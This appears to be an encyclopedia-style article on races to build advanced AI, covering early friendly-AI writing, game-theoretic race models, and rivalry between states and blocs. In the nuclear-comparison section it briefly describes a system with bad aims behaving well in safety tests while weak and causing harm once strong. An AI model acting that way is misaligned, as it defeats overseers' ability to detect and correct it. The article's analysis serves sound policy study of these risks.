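# Race dynamics in the development of friendly AI: rivalry between states and blocs, and its effects on funding, security and institutions

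## The idea of a race to build friendly AI first

Friendly AI is advanced artificial intelligence designed to act safely and in keeping with human values. Most researchers now call it aligned AI. A race to build it begins when several companies or states each want to have the most advanced AI first. Safety work takes time, and a competitor that skips some of it may finish sooner, so the first to build the most advanced AI may well be whoever took the least care. Researchers have discussed this danger since the 2000s, but for years it interested few people outside a small circle of computer scientists and philosophers. By 2026, the US president and the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing about it in public.

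Eliezer Yudkowsky began *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) by observing that building a mind equal to a human one is a separate problem from making that mind do the world any good. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues defined friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. They focused on motives because nobody can guarantee outcomes. An engineer who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue cannot tell whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, but can see that it searches for winning positions. Stability matters because an AI that rewrites its own code might also rewrite its aims. They compared a stable AI to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. They feared that unfriendly AI would be indifferent more than malicious, because people need scarce resources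 to live and a powerful AI may have other uses for those resources.

Early on, Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that states could enforce a treaty against advanced AI, given its benefits and the competitive advantage it would bring, and they feared an arms race "won by the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". Their employer, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), chose to promote friendly AI instead. By about 2013, according to the essay *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, the institute planned to build a world-altering friendly AI itself. The essay argues that this plan predictably drew others into the race, including the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. As evidence, it cites a DeepMind co-founder who first encountered the idea of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced the company to an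 investor. One respondent on the same page points out that giving talks and making introductions is different from planning to build an AI, and doubts that DeepMind's founders ever saw the institute as a competitor to beat. That objection seems right, but warnings about powerful AI still publicized it.

### Why a lead of months might matter

In most industries the firm that comes second by half a year still does well. The case for treating AI differently rests on the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965: once AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. At the end of it may stand superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a much looser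 sense.)

In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong considered how AI could change the military balance between states. AI in weapons did not worry them much, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older arms, including nuclear ones. They thought the balance could be upset if one country had sole access, for a few months or years, to AI that does research. Once the leader's intelligence explosion began, a rival only months behind would be many generations of technology behind until its own explosion began. They thought a lead of one generation of weapons was unlikely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, but a lead of many generations might. A lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others is called a decisive advantage.

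*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. At that tenfold pace, a seven-month lead is worth seventy months of ordinary progress, or nearly six years. The lead would be worth less if ideas leaked, or if manufacturing and field trials delayed the new designs, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure protecting a nuclear deterrent. Even so, a government may act just because it thinks a rival might gain a decisive advantage.

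### How an AI race would differ from the nuclear race

Shulman and Armstrong compared an AI race to the race for the atomic bomb, mainly to show where the comparison fails. Five powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not turn its four-year monopoly into permanent control. They argued that, with a large enough speed-up, gaps of that length would let the leader in AI make its monopoly permanent, with far less money and far fewer deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its own. They called such a race "winner-take-all".

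A nuclear weapon does its harm when someone uses it, but an AI could cause a catastrophe while its makers are still developing it. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and concluded from informal calculations that this was extremely unlikely. Leaders have therefore never had to choose whether to give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of destroying everyone, and history offers little evidence of what they would do. With AI, they might face that choice without knowing it, because a system with bad aims could behave well in safety tests while it is weak and cause great harm once it is strong.

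Shulman and Armstrong thought that developers with plenty of time and a central, careful effort could very probably avoid these risks. A race takes that time away through particular engineering choices. More computing power lets AI systems run faster or in more copies, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. Systems that make decisions at such speed need very general methods, which are harder to predict and constrain. Everyone on Earth shares the risk of an accident, while the gains from being first go to one competitor, so each competitor has reason to accept more danger than the world would. The competitors who are most optimistic about the risk, or least concerned about it, are then the most likely to take the lead.

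In 2011 they also thought arms control would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable plants, but they believed AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across whole countries. A state that cheated in secret might also grow too strong to punish. Advanced AI has since turned out to need enormous quantities of specialised chips, in buildings that are hard to hide. For example, an investors' newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, cites a Reuters count, based on documents and contracts, of more than $3.2 billion in Chinese computing projects that call for restricted American chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long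 run, which would again make development hard to inspect.

A 2011 analysis concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find AI harder to control.

### Hostility between states, and the risk of talking about it

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected governments to take over AI development eventually, and argued that hostility between governments racing to build AI would make them more willing to take risks, worsen their motives, and impair their judgement.

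One proposal for friendly AI was that it should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Tomasik feared that a government in a cold war would be reluctant to count the enemy's people among those whose wishes matter, and more willing to build the AI as a weapon. An AI could then do exactly what its makers intended and still be bad for much of the world. He also reasoned that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing.

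Tomasik thought some effects of rivalry might not be harmful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that competing teams would withhold safety discoveries from each other. Tomasik answered that they would also withhold discoveries about capability, which would slow everyone down, and that he could not tell which effect was larger. He also thought a race between governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

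A friend asked Tomasik whether governments would start the race earlier if they learned how much was at stake. An earlier discussion at West Point, the US military academy, suggested that they might. The philosopher David Chalmers had talked about the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff there, and they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Tomasik took the worry seriously but tentatively favored speaking about the issue. He reasoned that the basic idea was already in popular films, that governments could not design ways to check on each other without knowing what they were checking, and that those that thought about the problem decades ahead would still have time to negotiate.

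Later events do not settle the matter. The West Point discussion suggests that silence would have achieved little, because soldiers grasped the logic of the race as soon as someone described the technology. But early warning has not produced the calm he hoped for in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence, but fear that American talk of a race could push it into one.

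### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual model of the problem is a game between two states, each of which either races or pauses. The numbers in the table only rank each state's outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell gives State A's number first, then State B's.

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B pauses, State A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If State B races, State A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. State A therefore does better by racing whatever State B does. The same is true for State B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone.

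The result depends on how each state ranks the outcomes. If each came to think that a joint pause was better even than winning, the 3s and 4s would change places, and pausing would become the best response to a rival that pauses. The game would then be a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both sides pause and another in which both race. Which one they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will pause.

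The table also assumes that the two states are equally capable and that losing is worse than a race in which nobody is careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) relaxes these assumptions in a model of two states that either race or pause. Their choice depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from AI that nobody controls, and uncertainty about the technology. A leader may be able to pause while still ahead, while the state behind it is tempted to take less care in order to catch up. If a careless race is likely to end in uncontrolled AI, the 2 in the bottom right-hand cell is too high, because the winner suffers the disaster along with everyone else.

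Shulman and Armstrong's own 2011 model replaced the four cells with quantities: the number of competitors, how much luck affects development times, how much faster a competitor can move by accepting a given risk, and how strongly each competitor wants to be the first to build safe AI. Work on such models uses a few words in a narrow sense.

| Term | Meaning in the race models |
|---|---|
| Capability | How able a competitor is to build the AI, apart from any risks it takes |
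| Capability gap | The difference in capability between the leader and the runner-up |
| Safety level | The probability, between 0 and 1, that the winner's AI causes no disaster |
| Enmity | How much worse a rival's safe victory is than one's own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as disaster) |
| Decisiveness | How strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning |

### Who competes at the end of 2026

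Tomasik expected the US military to seize the leading project from Google or Facebook at some point, but that has not happened. Companies build the most advanced AI, mostly in the United States and China. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists Chinese companies that include large firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The leading six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

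States support the companies with money, chips, protection and permission. The US government decides which chips American firms may sell to China, and has loosened those controls at some times and tightened them at others. It also decides how heavily to regulate its own companies, and the Trump administration has promised to remove what it regards as unnecessary barriers to winning. Sometimes several states with a shared political system or alliance act as a single competitor, or bloc. The result is an untidy mixture of the two races that Tomasik compared, with private developers competing inside each country and the governments behind them competing with each other.

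American systems lead on most measures. In late November 2026 the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index of many tests kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about seven months, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reported in late 2026. ChinaTalk would add two months, since American companies often hold back their strongest models before release. By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published by the state-run China Daily on 9 October 2026, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The choice of tests affects the measured gap, and Artificial Analysis had recently added some on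 which Chinese models do worse. Still, a gap of 18 points out of 65 is hard to reconcile with 3 percent, and most of the independent estimates are near half a year or a little more.

A seven-month lead is short enough to frighten the leader, but the leader could also use that time for safety. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

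### Funding, security and the standing of institutions

The race affects funding, security and institutions well beyond the laboratories. Governments and investors who fear a rival fund work they would otherwise have put off, though not necessarily work on safety. A competitor that cannot build the best model may try to steal it, mainly by copying the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The race also affects the standing of institutions, including those that win it. A government, an army or a company holds its position partly because others need what it does, and advanced AI may do that work instead. The resulting loss of function or bargaining power is called institutional obsolescence.

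Rivalry can bring a developer of friendly AI more money and better protection than it would otherwise get, but it also takes away the time needed for safety work, and the winner of the race may not survive.

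## How a race lowers safety: the basic model

In the prisoner's dilemma a competitor either races or pauses, but real developers can skip some safety work and keep the rest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety a team would give up to win, and how that amount depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and many researchers who later modelled AI races have built on it or disputed it.

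### The rules

The model has n teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and one team's capability doesn't depend on another's. Each team then picks a safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

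For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. A weaker team with capability 1.2 can beat it by cutting its own safety to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.7. The weaker team's AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

Only the winner builds an AI, so the losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 1 − e (where e stands for enmity) if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

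Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, a weak team has little hope of catching a strong one by taking risks, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being less careful than the others. As µ approaches 0, the only Nash equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

### When no team knows how good it is

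Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what people and money they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find that level by considering what happens when one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, while the others keep theirs the same.

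The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. Taking the victory from a rival is therefore worth the difference, se, so the team gains ε × se/µ from its higher chance of winning.

But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case it has made its own AI more dangerous without gaining anything, an average loss of ε/n.

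In equilibrium the gain and the cost must be equal, because otherwise the team would want to change its safety level:

se/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en)

Safety cannot go above 1, so every team takes full precautions if µ ≥ en. If µ is smaller, the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

In this calculation, adding teams reduces the harm each team can expect from cutting safety, but doesn't make it any easier to gain an edge that way. Each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose has little reason to keep its own AI safe. With a hundred teams, each would suffer from its own carelessness only one time in a hundred.

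When enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and µ = 2, the risk depends on the number of teams. If there are two teams, each chooses s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk. If there are five, each chooses s = 2/5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent.

### Why knowledge can make the race more dangerous

Now let each team learn its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It wins if every rival is weaker, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Balancing gain against cost as before gives

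s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

Stronger teams choose more safety than weaker ones. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team at 1.6 chooses 0.8 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, by 0.8 to 0.2 after subtracting safety from capability. Because a weak team wins only against even weaker rivals, a dangerous AI gets built only if every team in the race is weak.

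If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s minus the gap, and that is also roughly what it would get from winning. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as (1 − e)s is at least s minus the gap, which is the same as saying that s is no more than the gap divided by e. The leader takes as much safety as it can without provoking the runner-up:

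s = gap/e, up to a maximum of 1.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The entries for two teams are easy to check. With private information, the stronger team's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, which leaves a risk of one third. With public information, the gap between the teams' capabilities averages 2/3, but any part of a gap above 1 adds no safety, because the team is already fully safe at 1. Average safety is therefore only about 0.58.

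Making capabilities public raises the risk in close races and lowers it in lopsided ones. If the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, the risk with private information is again 25 percent, but public information reduces it to zero because the leader can see that it would win even with full safety. With these values of e and µ, public information increases the risk on average.

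The difference grows as capability becomes more important. At µ = 4, two teams run a risk of 8 percent with private information and 23 percent with public information. Private information is dangerous only when all the teams are weak at once, which quickly becomes rare as µ rises. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes rare much more slowly. If µ and e are both low, public information can be safer than private. But in this model the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team then learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

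Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for true information that does harm when people learn it. Armstrong and colleagues found one in their model but drew only cautious advice from it. They thought outsiders would have little control over what the teams knew, and that secrecy, even where it reduced the risk, would make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

They put more hope in reducing the number of teams. If five teams with no information merged into two, the risk in the table would fall from 60 percent to zero. Extra teams always add to the danger when capabilities are public or entirely unknown. With private information, extra teams can reduce the danger if µ is high. At e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and only 0.5 percent with five, because five teams are rarely all weak. Splitting teams up would still be an odd policy, since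 it would work only if the new teams forgot what they knew about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which a more fragmented industry devotes more of a fixed pool of resources to speed, which also counts against splitting.

### Adding luck

In the basic model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model for two states but let the one with the lower score sometimes win. The chance of winning depends on the lead in score and on decisiveness, m:

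chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning. The chance rises to 65 percent at m = 6 and to more than 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, which makes sense, since a state will not give up much safety for a slightly better chance of winning. They also found that public information is more dangerous than private information only in decisive races. In the case they plotted, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous when decisiveness (m) was above 6, and private information was more dangerous below that.

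As decisiveness falls, meaning that luck plays a larger part in who wins, safety improves faster when information is public than when it is private. The reason is how close the race is. When two states know that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety may decide the result, so both cut deeply. If luck then matters more, the same cut helps much less, and both quickly become more careful. States with private information are usually further apart than they know. A little luck hardly changes the stronger state's chance of winning, so neither has much reason to change its behavior.

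The figure of 6 is not a general threshold. At those values of µ and enmity, the original formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under both kinds of information, so publicity would add almost no risk even in a perfectly decisive race. With µ = 2 and e = 1, it added 9 percentage points. One part of the earlier result still holds: states that know nobody's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

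Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the two effects of information with four episodes from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Long-range missiles: high risk |
| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans could not check this, believed that they were far behind, and built in a hurry. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would have helped there, but it intensified the space race, because the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it had a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after Sputnik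 he revived it, and a satellite was in orbit within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil, which everyone knew to be well behind the nuclear powers, chose not to compete.

These stories illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. The model is about accidents with a technology while its developer is using it, whereas the main danger in the missile race was war, and a failed satellite launch endangers very few people. The table also has only one episode in each cell, chosen by people who already had the theory, so it was unlikely to contradict the theory.

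AI is harder to classify. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high once the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. The race to build advanced AI has probably become more decisive by that standard since 2013, because companies now make most of their progress by enlarging and refining one broad family of models. Companies can also use public tests to judge roughly where their rivals stand, although they often keep their strongest systems internal for months. A narrow gap between competitors lowers safety most when the race is decisive and the competitors are well informed.

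### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption may be that only the winner can cause a disaster, since trailing developers also train and test powerful systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues tried a version in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. States become less careful in this version because part of the benefit of one state's caution goes to its rival. For example, two states with no information, e = 1 and µ = 2 run no risk in the basic model when nothing is left to luck. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, both states halve their safety and the risk rises to 50 percent.

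The model also leaves out time, so teams choose once and learn nothing along the way. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind teams gradually reducing their precautions in response to one another, but they calculated only where that process would end. In reality, a developer might wait until it knows how to reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines that choice for states. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

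The model gives all teams the same enmity, e, so it does not show whose enmity limits the leader's safety. In the argument for public information above, it is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader that would not much mind losing must still take risks if its rival would hate to lose.

The basic model also gives teams no way to stay out of the race. Each team has its capability from the start and spends nothing to enter, whereas most states never began a nuclear weapons programme, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out. Newer models, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let competitors pause.

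Finally, the basic model assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. Some safety work probably makes a product better, since customers want an AI that follows instructions, and a company known for accidents will lose business. The first precautions would then not reduce performance, so a race would not remove them. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Trager and others, who let the trade-off between safety and speed vary. They found that states choose more safety when the first precautions slow them down little and later ones slow them down a lot. The basic model is therefore too pessimistic about ordinary care, but this objection is weaker for precautions that only slow a project down, such as waiting months for test results.

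### A race of many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that unfolds over time. Teams need a certain number of development steps to reach a final prize, and they earn a smaller income at each step. At every step, a team can work safely at speed 1, which costs extra money, or unsafely at a higher speed, S. A team that always works unsafely has a probability p of losing everything it has earned, and one that does so half the time runs half that risk. Some teams always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others start safely and then copy whatever their opponent did in the previous step. Teams tend to imitate whoever is doing well, so successful strategies spread.

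The results depend on how far away the prize is. If it is distant, income earned along the way matters most, and safe strategies usually spread. If it is near and large, speed matters most, and there are three possibilities.

If two teams are both safe or both unsafe, each expects half the prize, but unsafe teams get it S times sooner and keep it with probability 1 − p. Both teams are therefore better off safe if S(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/S.

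Safety spreads under a different condition. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of ½. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, for a total of 1½, which is again multiplied by S(1 − p). Safety has the advantage only if ½ is greater than 1½ × S(1 − p), so p must be above 1 − 1/(3S).

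When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the two risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, teams become safe without regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all do better if they were all safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway. Han and colleagues called this range the dilemma zone and thought it needed regulation. Below 33 percent, they thought regulation would do harm, because teams gain more from speed than they lose through setbacks. Adding teams widens the dilemma zone, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the prize.

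Han and colleagues' results agree with the basic model about the number of competitors, and add that a race can be harmful at one level of risk and harmless at another. But the claim that low risks call for more speed does not apply to a disaster that affects everyone. In the main version of their model, only the careless team suffers from a setback. They also tried setbacks that the competitors share, which left their three zones for a near prize unchanged, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. The public would not accept a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, even if a company might accept the same risk of bankruptcy.

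Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers predicted that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk also did not predict how safely they played.

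The opponent's choices did matter. In an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the odds of an unsafe choice were over 80 percent higher after the opponent had made one, other things being equal. The evidence for the effect in their title is weaker. Among players who had just chosen safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe work, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the effect of position seems to have disappeared or reversed. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rivals copy each other's unsafe choices better than the idea that falling behind drives them to take risks. The players also risked only their own winnings, and nobody knows whether governments would behave the same way.

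### A race to deploy first

In all these models, a competitor chooses how careful to be. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) instead asked when one of two rivals will deploy an AI that may not be safe. The approach comes from investment theory, where a company facing an uncertain project often does best to wait.

Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it is safe, and D the cost of a disaster to each side. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect

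Leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: −(1 − q)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever qV is greater than I, however large the disaster would be.

Suppose that I = 1, q = 0.8 and D = 20. Leading is better than following once V passes 1.25, but deploying the AI is better than not deploying it only once V passes 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each rushes to deploy, although both would have a payoff of zero if neither did. If the disaster were ten times worse, the upper limit would rise to 51.25 but the lower one would stay at 1.25, so the suicide region would grow and the race would not slow.

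The basic model gives nearly the opposite answer, that fear of a disaster deters teams from cutting safety. In the model, e is the harm of losing to a safe rival as a fraction of the harm of a disaster. If people come to see a disaster as ten times worse than losing, e falls to 0.1. With µ = 2, five teams with no information would then raise their safety from 0.4 to 1.

The two models disagree because Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so patience protects nobody. In the basic model, a team that takes more care and still wins makes the world safer. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, where the rival is accelerating and cannot be deterred. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, set before the race begins, in which both sides can hold back if the expected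 harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. This seems a fair account of the difference, but it also means that the cancellation of D is more an assumption than a finding. If one side's restraint gives the other time to make its AI safer, D affects the decision again.

Fear of disaster can also speed up deployment. Suppose a competitor believes its own AI is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With D = 20, deploying first seems to prevent an expected loss of 2, which is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the competitor would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. If both sides believe their own AI is safer, at least one of them is wrong. Tan says that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all justified their part in the race by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals.

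Tan suggests changing the payoffs. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides together. A deposit of 40, twice the disaster's harm to one side, would do the same if the leader forfeited it for deploying an unsafe AI. He admits that no company or state could post a deposit on that scale for a global disaster, though a smaller one would still help.

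He is less sure about letting rivals inspect each other. Inspection reduces the pressure to rush while both are far from success, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, a laggard who sees that the leader is about to deploy may rush out something unsafe. Emery-Xu and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar view, that openness is most useful early, when luck still matters a lot, and most dangerous in the final stages of a close race.

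## Two similar countries and two opposed blocs compared

Two countries in a race have less reason to cut safety if their values are similar, and more reason if their capabilities are. Countries with similar values have little to fear from each other's victory, so enmity is low and neither gives up much safety to win. When capabilities are similar, a small cut in safety may decide who wins. Britain, for example, would hardly mind if the United States built the first superintelligence, and is also a long way behind it. Two hostile powers with similar capabilities would have a much stronger incentive to cut safety, and most real rivalries fall somewhere between these cases.

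### Low and high enmity in the basic model

Take two competitors and set µ, the maximum capability, at 1. Let an enmity of 1 stand for opposed blocs, each of which thinks the other's safe victory no better than a disaster. Let an enmity of 0.25 stand for similar countries, for which losing to a safe rival is a quarter as bad as a disaster. These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the enmity between real states. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these probabilities of disaster:

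| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar countries (e = 0.25) | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| Opposed blocs (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity helps in every column, but not equally. With no information, each side takes full precautions whenever enmity is 0.5 or less, so reducing it below that makes no difference.

Reducing enmity helps least when each side knows only its own capability. Even with enmity close to zero, the formula gives a risk of 33 percent. If a weak competitor alone became much more careful, the main effect would be to help even weaker and less careful rivals win.

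With public information, the lower enmity cuts the risk by about two thirds, because a friendly runner-up is more willing to let the leader win. At e = 0.25, the leader takes full precautions if its capability lead is at least 0.25, and two competitors with random capabilities are at least that far apart 56 percent of the time. At e = 1, the leader would need a lead as large as the whole range of capability. Similar countries therefore have good reason to show each other their progress, while opposed blocs gain nothing from doing so at these values.

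These figures are averages over every possible gap. In a particular race with public information, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity:

- Friendly rivals 0.05 apart: safety is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent.
- Hostile rivals 0.5 apart: safety is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent.

The friendly pair is in more danger because the two countries are almost exactly level, and shared values do not protect countries that evenly matched if each would still rather win. Low enmity does reduce the gap needed for a given level of safety, so friendly rivals only 0.125 apart would be as safe as the hostile pair.

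### What changes when the competitor is a bloc

Allies can pool money, talent and equipment, and their alliance reduces the number of competitors. But the rivalry between two blocs may be more bitter than the rivalries it replaced. In the basic model with no information, the safety level is µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of competitors. Halving the number of competitors therefore does not improve safety if it also doubles the enmity.

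Suppose four countries have an enmity of 0.25 and µ is again 1. Each takes full precautions, so there is no risk. If they form two blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 50 percent. If all four had started with an enmity of 1, forming two blocs would have reduced the risk from 75 percent to 50 percent.

Ideology can raise enmity further. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the slogan means that a rival's victory is worse than a disaster, which would make enmity (e) greater than 1. The basic model doesn't allow this, but putting e = 2 into the formula for two blocs with no information gives a risk of 75 percent, so the 50 percent in the table is not an upper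 limit.

Pooling may also widen the gap between blocs. Mateusz, in a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, notes that China depends on American allies for some of what it needs to develop AI, above all chips. A bloc that stays united can therefore slow its rival as well as speed up its own work, at least until the rival can make those things itself.

A bloc is hard to hold together, however. An ally that expects to share in the victory anyway has reason to leave the cost to the largest member. Members may disagree about how much risk to accept, and the cautious ones may have no say over the laboratory taking the risk. Each additional member is also another place where secrets can leak, as happened when a Soviet spy joined the American bomb project with the British team. Such a leak narrows the gap between the blocs without making them less hostile.

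### Whose values a bloc's AI would serve

If Canada and Norway were competing, few people would worry about whose values the winning AI served. Between opposed blocs, the question matters a great deal and is much of the reason enmity is high. An AI may be friendly only to the people who built it. Tomasik worried about this, and Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

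Mateusz finds that arguments for an American race usually run together four separate claims:

1. AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to have that advantage.
3. The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Racing is still the best course after allowing for how other countries would respond.

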